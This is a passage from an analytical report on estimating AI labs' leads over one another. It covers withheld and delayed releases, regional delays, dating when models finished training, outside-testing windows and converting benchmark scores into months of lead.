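In February 2022, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL-E 2, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI therefore had a working version by the end of February at the latest, 12 weeks before Google's paper. If Google finished Imagen a month before publishing, the minimum under Irpan's rule, OpenAI was nearly eight weeks ahead, more than the gap between the two papers suggests. If Google held Imagen for longer than 12 weeks, it might have been first. A delay that long is plausible, since DeepMind kept Gopher unpublished for a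 year.

The first DALL-E may also have been in development long before OpenAI announced it. *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) seems to describe DALL-E or a forerunner the year before the announcement. Even if that reading is right, the article shows only that a project was under way, not when the model finished training.

Google may instead have had Imagen already and published it in response to DALL-E 2. Part of the paper certainly was a response. The critique by Marcus and his colleagues appeared in April 2022, so Google's team must have finished assembling DrawBench in the last few weeks before publication. The model looks older. Saharia and colleagues trained the main version for 2.5 million steps, along with many smaller versions to compare ways of reading the prompt. It's hard to see a team doing all of this from nothing, plus the human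 ratings, in 40 days, so Google was almost certainly well into the project before OpenAI's paper came out. We don't know whether it then hurried to publish. The paper calls DALL-E 2 "concurrent work", which would be accurate either way.

The two labs also built on the same published methods. Both systems are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and can then generate new ones by starting with pure noise and removing it step by step. Both generate a picture of 64 by 64 pixels and enlarge it twice. They differ mainly in how they process the prompt. DALL-E 2 first turns it into a numerical summary of a suitable picture, using CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on captioned pictures. Imagen generates the picture directly from the prompt, using a large Google language model trained only on text. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, describes Imagen's architecture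 as the simpler of the two.

To make the picture follow the prompt, both rely on a technique called classifier-free guidance. During training, the model sometimes gets no caption, so it learns to predict the noise in a picture z both with a caption c and without one. When drawing, it exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}(z, c) = w\,\epsilon(z, c) + (1 - w)\,\epsilon(z)$$

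Classifier-free guidance uses a weight, w, to control how closely a picture follows its caption. At w = 1 the caption has its ordinary influence, and a larger w makes the picture follow it more closely. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans, two of Imagen's authors, had published the technique in 2021, and OpenAI used it in DALL-E 2. Google adapted Imagen's drawing network from a design by Alex Nichol and Prafulla Dhariwal, two of DALL-E 2's authors. Irpan considers classifier-free guidance the key piece behind the 2022 wave of image models. He thinks their makers developed them simultaneously, which he says is common in machine learning, where people working on the same problem tend to find the same good ideas within a few months of each other.

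Casper and colleagues disagree, calling Stable Diffusion and Midjourney copycats of DALL-E 2 and reporting that Stability AI confirmed DALL-E 2 as a principal source of inspiration. Both accounts can be partly right about Stable Diffusion, since its method predates the DALL-E 2 paper but OpenAI's success may have encouraged Stability AI to use it. For Imagen, shared methods are the best-supported explanation, and they are consistent with Google having had a model before April. The evidence leans towards OpenAI having finished first, because its model is documented in February and Google's is not documented until May. But a 40-day gap between the papers is too short to settle the order or show the size of any lead.

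### Later image models

Google kept announcing image models long before most people could use them. It announced Imagen 2 in May 2023 but shared no samples until December, when it opened the model to approved cloud customers, as Creative Bloq reported. OpenAI published the *DALL·E 3 system card* (2023) on 3 October. Google was therefore earlier than OpenAI if you count its May announcement, but later if you count the day its customers got access. Google showed Imagen 3 at its developer conference in May 2024, then gave it first to selected creators and later to selected cloud customers, according to VentureBeat.

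Image generation has since moved into general-purpose models. The *'Google Imagen' directory*, a reading list kept by the writer Gwern, dates Imagen 4 to 2025, along with Nano Banana and Nano Banana Pro, two image generators in Google's Gemini family. Google Cloud's *Generate and edit images on Vertex AI* recommends Gemini's built-in generator over Imagen 4 by default, partly because users can edit a picture by talking to the model. Launch dates are now even less informative about what a lab can do, because it can release a general model with image generation switched off. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, whose image generation it showed months before users could try it.

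## Why do labs hold models back, and why do they sometimes show them early?

Testing a finished model and writing it up takes time. Meta needed nearly four months for OPT-175B, even with no obvious reason to wait. A lab that waits much longer has usually chosen to. It may fear misuse, want to keep its methods from rivals, or expect legal trouble in some countries. It may also lack the chips to serve many users, or still be working on the product. But labs also have reasons to hurry, which can lead them to announce a model before they can deliver it.

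### The fear of misuse and the fear of coming second

OpenAI held back its GPT-3 paper, according to an employee interviewed for Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* (2022), an Oxford thesis that draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research. "GPT-3 existed for a long time before the paper came out," said the employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron. He said delaying the paper was one of the things OpenAI could do for "AGI stuff". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means a system with the wide range of mental abilities that people have. Cameron didn't elaborate, but Shevlane connects the remark to a common worry that labs will build AGI before anyone knows how to make it safe. A paper showing how well a huge model works might speed up AGI's arrival by encouraging other labs to build similar models.

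Connor Leahy, who worked on an open copy of GPT-3, thought the paper did this. He told Shevlane that researchers had widely considered it silly to simply make models bigger, that this belief had slowed progress, and that OpenAI "torched all of that". On this view, a few months' delay achieved little. Cameron seems to have partly agreed, saying that a delay of months "doesn't really count".

He also described the wait as white-knuckle, because it would be "really costly if someone releases their paper" first. The longer OpenAI held back GPT-3, the greater the risk that another lab would publish something similar. If another lab published first, it would get the credit, and OpenAI's paper would look like a follow-up. This affects researchers' careers, since AI labs often hire, and sometimes promote, based on published papers.

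In hindsight OpenAI could have waited longer, because DeepMind didn't train Gopher until the end of 2020. But OpenAI couldn't have known this in the spring. A lab usually knows no more about its rivals' unpublished models than the public does, so it has to guess how far ahead it is when it decides how long to wait.

OpenAI also tried to keep the paper from attracting attention. According to Cameron, the researchers deliberately wrote "a really big, dull paper" full of graphs and analysis. They gave little prominence to examples of GPT-3's writing, and OpenAI published no blog post about the paper. This worked for almost two months. Shevlane found that Google searches for GPT-3 peaked in the week of 19 to 25 July 2020, after early API users had begun showing what the model could do.

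Google was more worried about what ordinary users might do with a model. In late 2022, Zoubin Ghahramani of Google said in an interview that letting people "produce stuff en masse without any controls" would not be responsible at that stage. Four weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT for free (Fortune, 2023). Google followed with Bard within four months. It probably decided that it could not wait any longer, though it may have solved its safety problems in that time.

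Fear of misuse and commercial interest are hard to separate, because both lead a lab to keep control of its model. Offering GPT-3 only through an API let OpenAI block harmful uses and charge for every use. Shevlane allows that the arrangement may have been mainly a business strategy, with the protection against misuse "coming as a bonus". This uncertainty doesn't matter much for measuring a lead, since the model reaches the public late for either reason.

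### DeepMind's rules on publishing

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and several required approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of the report. Former DeepMind scientists said the company was reluctant to release work that might help competitors or make Gemini, its main family of models, look weak beside rivals such as GPT-4.

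The Financial Times spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Everything known about the rules comes from this one newspaper report, but DeepMind defended the changes, so the report was probably broadly right. There seem to be no reports of a later change to the embargo. In August, Fortune (2026) described it as covering "some strategically sensitive generative-AI papers".

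The embargo applies to papers, so Google can still launch a model without publishing the methods behind it. A ranking of labs by their papers will therefore place DeepMind up to six months too late on embargoed work, but a ranking by product launches won't be affected. Outsiders can't correct for this by moving every DeepMind paper back six months, because they don't know which papers were embargoed. Before the embargo, DeepMind had held Gopher back for twice as long.

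Worry about Gemini looking weak may stop DeepMind from publishing an unflattering result at all. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers said DeepMind held back work showing that Google's models performed worse. If so, its published results make its models look better than they are. But researchers also said it held back work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so protecting Gemini's reputation can't be the whole explanation.

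The policy may also have led some staff to leave DeepMind. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to figures from the research firm Zeki cited by Fortune. Zeki's researchers think the tighter rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for scientists. This is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from DeepMind's other problems. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), employees blamed aggressive poaching, frustration at being behind, and the hope of getting rich on shares in labs that had not yet gone public.

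Google has also released a model before publishing its documentation. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, claiming that the model beat competitors by "meaningful margins", but did not publish a model card (a short document on how a lab built and tested a model) until three weeks later. Google had promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks (Fortune, 2025). Dating Gemini 2.5 Pro by its model card would place it three weeks after its public release.

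### The release date depends on the country

A model can be public in one country and unavailable in another. The most thorough count of these cases is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 language model releases by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between June 2018 and May 2026. It records which models reached the EU and the UK later than the US, or not at all, and gives the most likely reason, judged from public sources.

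Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, with about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. GovAI counts 68 cases in all and attributes them as follows:

| Main cause | Cases | Share of the 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 56 | 82% |
| Other causes, including computing limits, language support and product readiness | 9 | 13% |
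| Neither of these | 3 | 4% |

The 68 cases probably cover fewer than 68 models. Eleven per cent of 375 is about 41 and seven per cent is about 26, which add up to roughly 68, so a model that a company withheld from both markets seems to count twice.

GovAI calls its attributions tentative, and they may overstate the role of regulation because the researchers relied on public information, and a company would probably rather blame a regulator than admit its product isn't ready. Still, the pattern within the data supports a legal explanation. The main obstacle appears to be data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data, and models that handle images, audio or video faced greater barriers than text models. The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, but the EU has enforced them more aggressively and taken longer to clarify how they apply to language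 models, which fits its higher rate of delays.

There is less support for blaming the EU's AI Act. In November 2024 the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) described European delays in which the law cited was the AI Act for OpenAI, the Digital Markets Act for Apple, and the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, for Meta. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model in its dataset, but the act's rules for general-purpose models only came into force in August 2025, so the study covers ten months of them. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026), John Lidiard, one of the study's researchers, said that the GDPR was the main cause of the delays and that policymakers should consider such delays when they write rules for AI.

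Most of these delays wouldn't change who appears to be ahead, because they didn't involve the best model at the time. The exception was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index. People in the EU got it in the web app 71 days later than Americans, though EU developers could use it through the API from the first day. The 71-day delay is large compared with o1's lead of a little over three months.

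The simple remedy is to date both labs' models from the first day the public anywhere could use them. Using European dates would make Meta look slower than it was, since Meta delayed the largest share of its releases there. The problem has also become rarer. GovAI found no case of a company delaying or withholding a publicly released model in either market in the first five months of 2026. By then labs were giving some models only to selected organisations, and US export controls had led Anthropic to withdraw others.

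### Too few chips, or an unfinished product

Every answer a model gives takes up computing power that the lab could use to train its next model. A lab might therefore finish a very large model and find that it doesn't have enough computing power to offer it to millions of people. It could publish the test results immediately and either sell the model later or use it to train a smaller one that takes less computing power to run. In that case, the lab's papers would give a fair idea of what it can build, while its products would lag behind.

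There is little direct evidence that labs hold models back because of cost or limited computing power. GovAI names computing limits among the causes of its nine non-regulatory cases, but those models were late in Europe, and the labs were already serving most of them in the US. Cost may well explain some of the longer delays between a lab's private models and its products, but labs have little reason to tell the public that they are short of chips.

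Delays due to unfinished work are easier to document. In May 2026 Google unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro at I/O, its annual developer conference, and promised to release it in June. According to Nolan, Google had missed three deadlines for the model by August, including the June one and another in mid-July. Meanwhile, it released three smaller models and said it had begun training Gemini 4. By October it had shelved 3.5 Pro, according to "Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model" (United Daily News, October 2026).

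Such a delay hides a lab's real position if the lab already has a capability it hasn't released. That would be true of Google if it had finished training the model and was still testing it or building the product. If it was still training the model because the results weren't good enough, it was behind. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that the model was in testing, which fits either explanation. Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on the company's failure to prioritise coding. If they are right, most of the delay was lost time, and it would be a mistake to credit Google with those months when comparing labs.

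### Showing a model before it is ready

An announcement costs much less than a release and brings some of the same benefits. A lab can use one to persuade customers to wait instead of signing up with a rival, and to show investors and job applicants that it is still competitive. In May 2026, Google had all of these reasons to announce a model early. Nolan describes Gemini 3.5 Pro as Google's intended answer to Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Google was already losing researchers to both companies.

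The date of I/O may also have influenced the timing as much as the model did. Google holds the conference every year and needs something to show there. It had also shown Imagen 3 at I/O before customers could use it.

Announcing early makes a lab look further ahead than it is. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026, so anyone who counted announcements and believed Google's claims would have put Google less than two months behind. By August, Google still had no comparable model on sale. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's strongest released model ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs on his firm's index.

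Even when a lab releases a model as promised, customers may not get the version that was used for the published scores, as happened with DALL-E 2. Between a demo and a release, a lab may make a model better, cheaper or more restrictive, and any of these changes can affect its scores.

It is therefore risky to pair a demo's score with the release date, or a released model's score with the demo's date. To estimate what a lab could build, an analyst can use the demo's date and scores, provided that someone outside the lab has checked them. To estimate what the lab could offer customers, the analyst should retest the released model and use the release date. If a lab showed a strong model in the winter and sold a weaker one in the spring, the two models are separate entries on the timeline, and the second may not reach the capability being compared.

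### Why the delays don't average out

You might hope to solve all this by comparing many models. Some releases would be early and others late, and the errors would cancel. This works only if the delays are random and both labs wait equally long on average. For a set of paired models from labs A and B:

$$\text{average release gap} = \text{average lead} + (\bar{d}_B - \bar{d}_A)$$

The two d's are the labs' average lags, and the gap and the lead both measure how far B is behind A. Suppose the labs are exactly level, and each lab's lag varies from model to model with a standard deviation of three months. The difference between two independent lags then has a standard deviation of 3√2, or about 4.2 months, so one pair of releases is very weak evidence of who leads. With 18 independent pairs, the standard deviation of the average falls to one month. But if B routinely waits six months longer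 than A, the average gap will be about six months, give or take one, even though the labs are level. Collecting more releases would make that wrong estimate look more certain.

Labs do have such habits, because their lags follow from their strategies. Each motive shifts the public dates in its own way:

| Motive or cause | What it does to the public dates | How it makes the lab look |
|---|---|---|
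| Fear of misuse | Delays access, and sometimes the paper | Further behind |
| Keeping methods from rivals | Delays papers, but not necessarily launches | Further behind, if you count papers |
| Cost of serving the model | Delays general access | Further behind, if you count launches |
| Unfinished product work | Delays general access | Further behind, if you count launches |
| Protecting its reputation | Delays or removes unflattering results | Better than it is |
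| Law | Delays access in some countries | Further behind in those countries |
| Fear of being beaten, or wish for attention | Brings papers and announcements forward | Further ahead |

Correcting each lab's dates by a fixed amount wouldn't work for long, because labs change their strategies. Google published PaLM in April 2022 and gave outside developers no access for 11 months. Four years later it promised customers a model that it never managed to ship. A correction based on PaLM would increase the error in the later case by moving Google's date even earlier.

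A lab's lag can also depend on its lead, which is harder to correct for. A lab that wants to delay but also wants to publish first will wait until it thinks a rival is about to publish. Suppose lab A finishes a model on 1 January and lab B finishes an equally good one on 1 June. Lab B takes three months to publish, so its paper is due on 1 September. If lab A predicts this and publishes on 1 August, the papers appear one month apart, although A's lead was five months. If A's lead had been eight months, it could have waited longer and the papers would still have appeared one month apart.

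No lab can time its papers that well. Cameron's account describes a lab that wanted to wait and watched for rivals while it did, though this is only one person's memory of one paper. Labs that are behind also have the most to gain from announcing early, as Google did with Gemini 3.5 Pro. Both habits bring the public dates closer together than the dates when the labs built their models, so when two labs publish within weeks of each other, one may still have been many months ahead.

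## How can outsiders work out when a model was really finished?

To correct public dates for a lab's delays, you need to know when the lab finished its model, and labs rarely disclose this. Outsiders have to work it out from documents that labs published for other reasons or never meant to publish. Most of this evidence gives only an earliest date, before which training can't have ended, or a latest date, by which the lab must have had the model. The release date always works as a latest date, so the difficulty is usually in finding a tighter limit.

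| Evidence | What it gives |
|---|---|
| Lab's own statement in a paper or system card | The date itself, if "finished" is clear |
| Last date covered by the training data | Earliest date |
| Release of the chips, or opening of the computing cluster | Earliest date |
| Start of outside testing | Latest date for a working version, neither for the final one |
| Date in a checkpoint's name | Usually a latest date |
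| Executive's remark | Either, both or neither, depending on the wording |
| Leak or court record | Latest date for whatever it describes |

### What each kind of evidence is worth

The newest document in a model's training data gives the earliest date that training could have ended. If the data includes a news story from May, training ended in May or later. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) puts the cut-off for the vast majority of GPT-4's data at September 2021. By its own account, OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022, so the cut-off was correct as an earliest date but was 11 months too early to be much use. The cut-off is also approximate because, according to a footnote, the data included a small amount of more recent material.

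Hardware has the same weakness. If you know which cluster a lab used, you can add the shortest plausible training time to the day the cluster opened to get the earliest date the model could have been finished. Knowing only the type of chip is much less helpful. Epoch AI studied five chip designs from Nvidia's V100 onwards and found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Epoch couldn't identify the chips behind 24 of 88 frontier models, and OpenAI withheld all details of GPT-4's hardware.

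Outside testing shows that a lab had a working model by a certain day, but the lab may still have been training it. Testers often get a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved partway through training. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4.

Labs sometimes put a date in a checkpoint's name, but it may be the launch date. The GPT-4 report labels one version "March 14 GPT-4", after its launch date in 2023. OpenAI's staff had tested what was apparently the same version on 10 March, so it was finished at least four days before the date in its name.

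How precisely an executive's statement dates a model depends on its wording. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports a podcast interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had an early version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. That gives a latest date of November 2022 but no earliest date. Amodei also said Anthropic had held Claude back for safety reasons, which flatters the company, though Anthropic had already given much the same account in 2023.

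Leaks are better evidence that something existed than of what it was. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders estimate that OpenAI kept o1 secret for 10 months, counting from November 2023, when an OpenAI project called Q* already existed, to o1's release in September 2024. But Q* may have been an early experiment with the method, in which case the 10 months measure how long OpenAI had the idea, and the finished o1 could be much newer. Emails and testimony from a lawsuit are stronger evidence than a rumour, because emails are dated and witnesses are under oath, but they have the same problem. An email about a promising model in June doesn't show whether the lab went on training it until September.

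### Two worked cases

GPT-4 is an easy case because OpenAI gave the month when training ended. The *GPT-4 System Card* states that the model "finished training in August of 2022", and OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. The deployment lag was therefore between 195 days (if training ended on 31 August) and 225 days (if it ended on 1 August), or 6.4 to 7.4 months. This is a little longer than the six months that OpenAI's *GPT-4* page gives for safety work.

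In August 2022, OpenAI also began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4. This fits the date but adds little evidence for it, because the card doesn't give the day any of them first used the model.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is harder. Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, wrote that "Sonnet's training was conducted 9-12 months ago". Willison dates the essay to 29 January 2025, so the training took place between about the end of January and the end of April 2024. But Anthropic released two models under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024 and an improved one in October, roughly seven and three months before the essay. Subtracting gives four possible lags:

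| Version | Training ended 9 months before the essay | Training ended 12 months before the essay |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 release | 9 − 7 = 2 months | 12 − 7 = 5 months |
| October 2024 release | 9 − 3 = 6 months | 12 − 3 = 9 months |

Anthropic therefore held the model for between two and nine months. Each figure could be off by about half a month because the release dates are rounded.

Some of this range comes from Amodei's phrasing. "Conducted 9-12 months ago" could mean that the run ended sometime in that window, or that it lasted three months and ended nine months ago. Under the second reading, the only possible answers are two months and six. He also didn't say whether he meant pre-training or all of the training. If he meant only pre-training, Anthropic spent part of the lag on further training, so it held the finished model for less time than the table suggests.

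Two hints suggest a short lag. In the same essay, Amodei places Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15 months after the original GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. That points to the June version and a lag of two to five months. The second hint is that Sonnet, when asked, gives April 2024 as the end of its training data. Willison found this puzzling, because you would expect the data to stop before training starts. Perhaps Anthropic added newer text late in training, or perhaps the answer is wrong, since models are unreliable about their own training. If April is right, training can't have ended before then, and the June version was released less than three months after it was finished.

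The best guess for the June version is two to three months. That estimate depends on a chatbot's answer and on a guess about which model Amodei meant, so anyone using the date to calculate a lead should keep the wider range.

### How long outside testers get

Labs have published a fair number of dates for outside testing, which are an imperfect guide to how long they hold their models. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a Substack post by miclchen, collects these dates from system cards and testers' reports. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so each entry should be checked before use. The GPT-4 entry does match OpenAI's system card.

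| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Over 50 experts | Recruiting began about 7 months before release; length of access not stated |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Unnamed groups | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside experts | About 2.5 months before release |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
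| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing, with access from four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Access from 7 days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
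| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The two figures for o3 and o4-mini come from OpenAI's card and METR's report. Most of the windows are well below the 20 working days that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise reports that outside testers rarely get access more than a few weeks before a launch. Short windows affect test quality. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments would have taken too long.

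The list can't show that labs have gone from holding models for months to holding them for days, because a lab chooses when to let testers in and the testing window measures only the last part of the wait. Suppose Lab A finishes a model on 1 January, gives it to testers on 1 June and releases it on 8 June. The testers have it for a week, but the lab holds it for just over five months. Lab B finishes a model on 1 May, gives it to testers the same day and releases it on 1 June, so the testing window and the whole wait both last a month.

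A testing window can also be longer than the lag. GPT-4o's testers received snapshots from different stages of training, so their access began before OpenAI had finished the model.

The list is also a poor sample. It includes only models for which someone published the length of testing, and the testers and their tasks differ from row to row. Early on, there was often no testing period to report. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reported in May 2024 that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since then. So in some cases, the one-week testing periods of 2025 replaced no testing period at all. Buck and Anders think that labs now release models soon after finishing and testing them because competition has become fiercer. They may well be right, but the evidence has to come from end-of-training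 dates.

### From uncertain dates to a lead

If you have only a range for T, the date each lab reached a capability, you get lab A's smallest lead over lab B by pairing B's earliest date with A's latest, and the largest by doing the reverse:

$$L_{\min} = T_B^{\text{early}} - T_A^{\text{late}} \qquad L_{\max} = T_B^{\text{late}} - T_A^{\text{early}}$$

A negative lead means that B was ahead.

GPT-4 and the first Claude make a good test because they were released on the same day. Anthropic opened Claude to a wider group of customers on 14 March 2023, according to its *Introducing Claude* (2023). The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained by an AI* noted that the announcement was overshadowed by OpenAI's presentation of GPT-4 at the same time. Some partners had already used Claude in a closed beta in late 2022, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches Claude, a Chatbot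 To Rival OpenAI's ChatGPT*, which cites TechCrunch.

Anthropic had trained Claude long before. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company dated the training of the first version to "the spring of 2022" and explained that it had decided to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. Billy Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*, a profile for TIME, has a later date. He wrote that Anthropic had "just finished training" Claude in the summer of 2022, some three months before ChatGPT, which would be around the end of August. Both could be true if Anthropic did the pre-training in the spring and kept training the model into the summer. With GPT-4 finished at some point in August 2022, the two accounts give different leads:

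| Source of Claude's date | Claude finished | Anthropic's smallest lead | Anthropic's largest lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March to May 2022 | 2 months | 6 months |
| TIME | June to August 2022 | −1 month | 3 months |
| Either | March to August 2022 | −1 month | 6 months |

So Anthropic finished its model anywhere from six months before OpenAI to one month after. If every day in each range were equally likely, there would be only about a one in twelve chance that OpenAI finished first, because Claude would have to have been finished in August, and later that month than GPT-4. But that estimate is unreliable because it ignores Perrigo's "three months", which puts Claude at the very end of its range, where the two models are practically level.

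A bigger problem, which better dates wouldn't fix, is that these models were not equally good. GPT-4 topped Epoch's index for about a year after its release, so the first Claude didn't match it, and OpenAI was ahead at GPT-4's level. Perrigo describes Claude 3, released in March 2024, as outperforming GPT-4. If that was Anthropic's first model at that level, OpenAI's lead was at most 20 months, minus however long Anthropic held Claude 3 before releasing it.

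The lead can also be measured at the first Claude's level of capability. OpenAI had reached that level by August 2022 with GPT-4, but it might have got there earlier with a model it never described, perhaps a forerunner of ChatGPT. Anthropic can therefore have led by at most six months, and may not have led at all. Amodei's remark that Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT doesn't settle this, because it compares when Anthropic had a model with when OpenAI released one.

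### Models nobody hears about and rivals who haven't caught up

Outsiders can date Anthropic's first Claude only because the company later released a Claude and talked about the earlier one. If a lab trains a model, uses it and drops it without telling anyone, outsiders can't date it. The date of a lab's first known model at a given level is therefore the latest the lab could have reached that level. Lab A's lead over lab B is longer than it looks if A had an earlier secret model, and shorter or nonexistent if B did.

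There's some reason to think such models are common. Amodei wrote in the same essay that labs sometimes use their chips "to train larger models that are not yet ready", or models that needed more than one attempt. Willison recalls rumours that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the help of a larger, unreleased model called 3.5 Opus. Amodei denied that any larger model was involved in training Sonnet, but he didn't deny that Anthropic had one.

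The average lag will also tend to be too short, because you can calculate a lag only for a model that has been released. The average leaves out models that labs are still holding, including those they have held longest.

Something similar happens when a rival hasn't yet caught up. In his essay, which was mainly about the Chinese lab DeepSeek, Amodei estimated that DeepSeek-V3 was close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older. He seems to have subtracted two months from Sonnet's 9 to 12 because DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024. (If DeepSeek finished at the end of December, the upper figure should be 11.) But he added that Sonnet was still notably ahead on many tests, including some of Anthropic's own. DeepSeek hadn't caught up on those tests by January 2025, so Anthropic's lead on them was at least nine months and could have ended up much longer.

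Even that minimum is uncertain, because it assumes that DeepSeek had no better model in-house and relies on a claim by a rival's chief executive, who was arguing for controls on chip exports to China.

Leaving unfinished leads out of an average can make it too low. Suppose rivals matched two of a lab's models after 4 and 6 months and haven't matched a third after 11. Leaving out the third gives an average lead of 5 months. Counting it as 11 gives 7, but the third lead is still growing, so the average is at least 7 months. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and their statistical methods for it would work here too, given enough cases.

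### When does training stop?

OpenAI almost certainly finished pre-training GPT-4 in August 2022, but it kept training the model after that. It says on its GPT-4 page that it used feedback from ChatGPT users to improve the model's behaviour. ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, so OpenAI was still training GPT-4 on that day or later. Staff tested the launch version on 10 March 2023, so its training had ended by then. GPT-4's lag was between four days and about three and a half months if counted from the end of all training, compared with 6.4 to 7.4 months if counted from August.

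Which lag is right depends on the capability. OpenAI found that, on multiple-choice exam questions, the base model did as well on average as the version with further training from human feedback. OpenAI therefore had GPT-4's exam ability in August 2022, and the longer lag applies. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came with the later training. Someone comparing labs on truthfulness should use a later date, which OpenAI hasn't published.

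Training can also continue after release. OpenAI promised to update GPT-4 regularly as more people used it, and GPT-4o's testers were still receiving new snapshots in late June 2024, six weeks after the launch. An updated model may keep its old name. Anthropic released versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and October 2024, so a score measured that December and listed under "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" could belong to either one. Pairing the score with the June release date could credit Anthropic with the October model's abilities four months early.

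## How are benchmark scores turned into months of lead?

Measuring a lead requires a way to tell when two models are equally capable. Most people use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The difference between two models' scores is a capability gap in points, and converting it to months requires scores from other dates. There are at least three ways to do this. Three methods give 56, 112 and 126 days for OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in December 2025.

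### Putting different tests on one scale

No single benchmark stays useful long enough to compare two labs for years. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models score so close to 100% that the test no longer separates them. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may therefore have no useful test in common. To get around this, Epoch AI built the ECI, which combines 41 benchmarks. It works out how hard each benchmark is from the scores of models that took several of them.

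Epoch assumes that every model has a single underlying ability, C, and that every benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is then:

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. If the benchmark has a steep slope, a small gain in ability raises the score a lot, so the benchmark distinguishes similar models well but saturates quickly.

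Suppose an old model gets 50% on an easy test and has never taken a hard one. A second, newer model gets 90% on the easy test and 10% on the hard one. A third model took only the hard test and got 50%. If both tests have a slope of 0.2, the second model is 11 points above the difficulty of the easy test and 11 points below that of the hard test. The third model is therefore 22 points above the first, although the two never took the same test. This estimate depends entirely on the second model. If its developer had trained it specifically for the easy test, the estimated gap between the other two would be too large. Epoch has many models that connect tests in this way, so one misleading connection does less harm, and it requires at least four benchmark results to score a model.

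The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It intends the scale to be linear, so that going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150, but labs may take longer to make one of these gains than the other.

Because Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together, new results can change the score of a model that nobody has retested, and even which lab is ahead. In a comparison of American and Chinese models, Epoch scored Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 152.03. In a later study of open-weight models, their scores were 153.45 and 153.72, so Google went from about two points ahead to about a quarter of a point behind. Epoch had also begun scoring the stronger GPT-5.2 Pro separately, so new data was not the only cause of the change.

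Scores from different versions of the index aren't interchangeable either. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the institute, Anthropic keeps its own version, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's because too few results link Anthropic's private tests to the public ones. If Anthropic announced an internal score five points above OpenAI's public one, you couldn't convert the gap into months of lead.

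### Three ways to get from points to months

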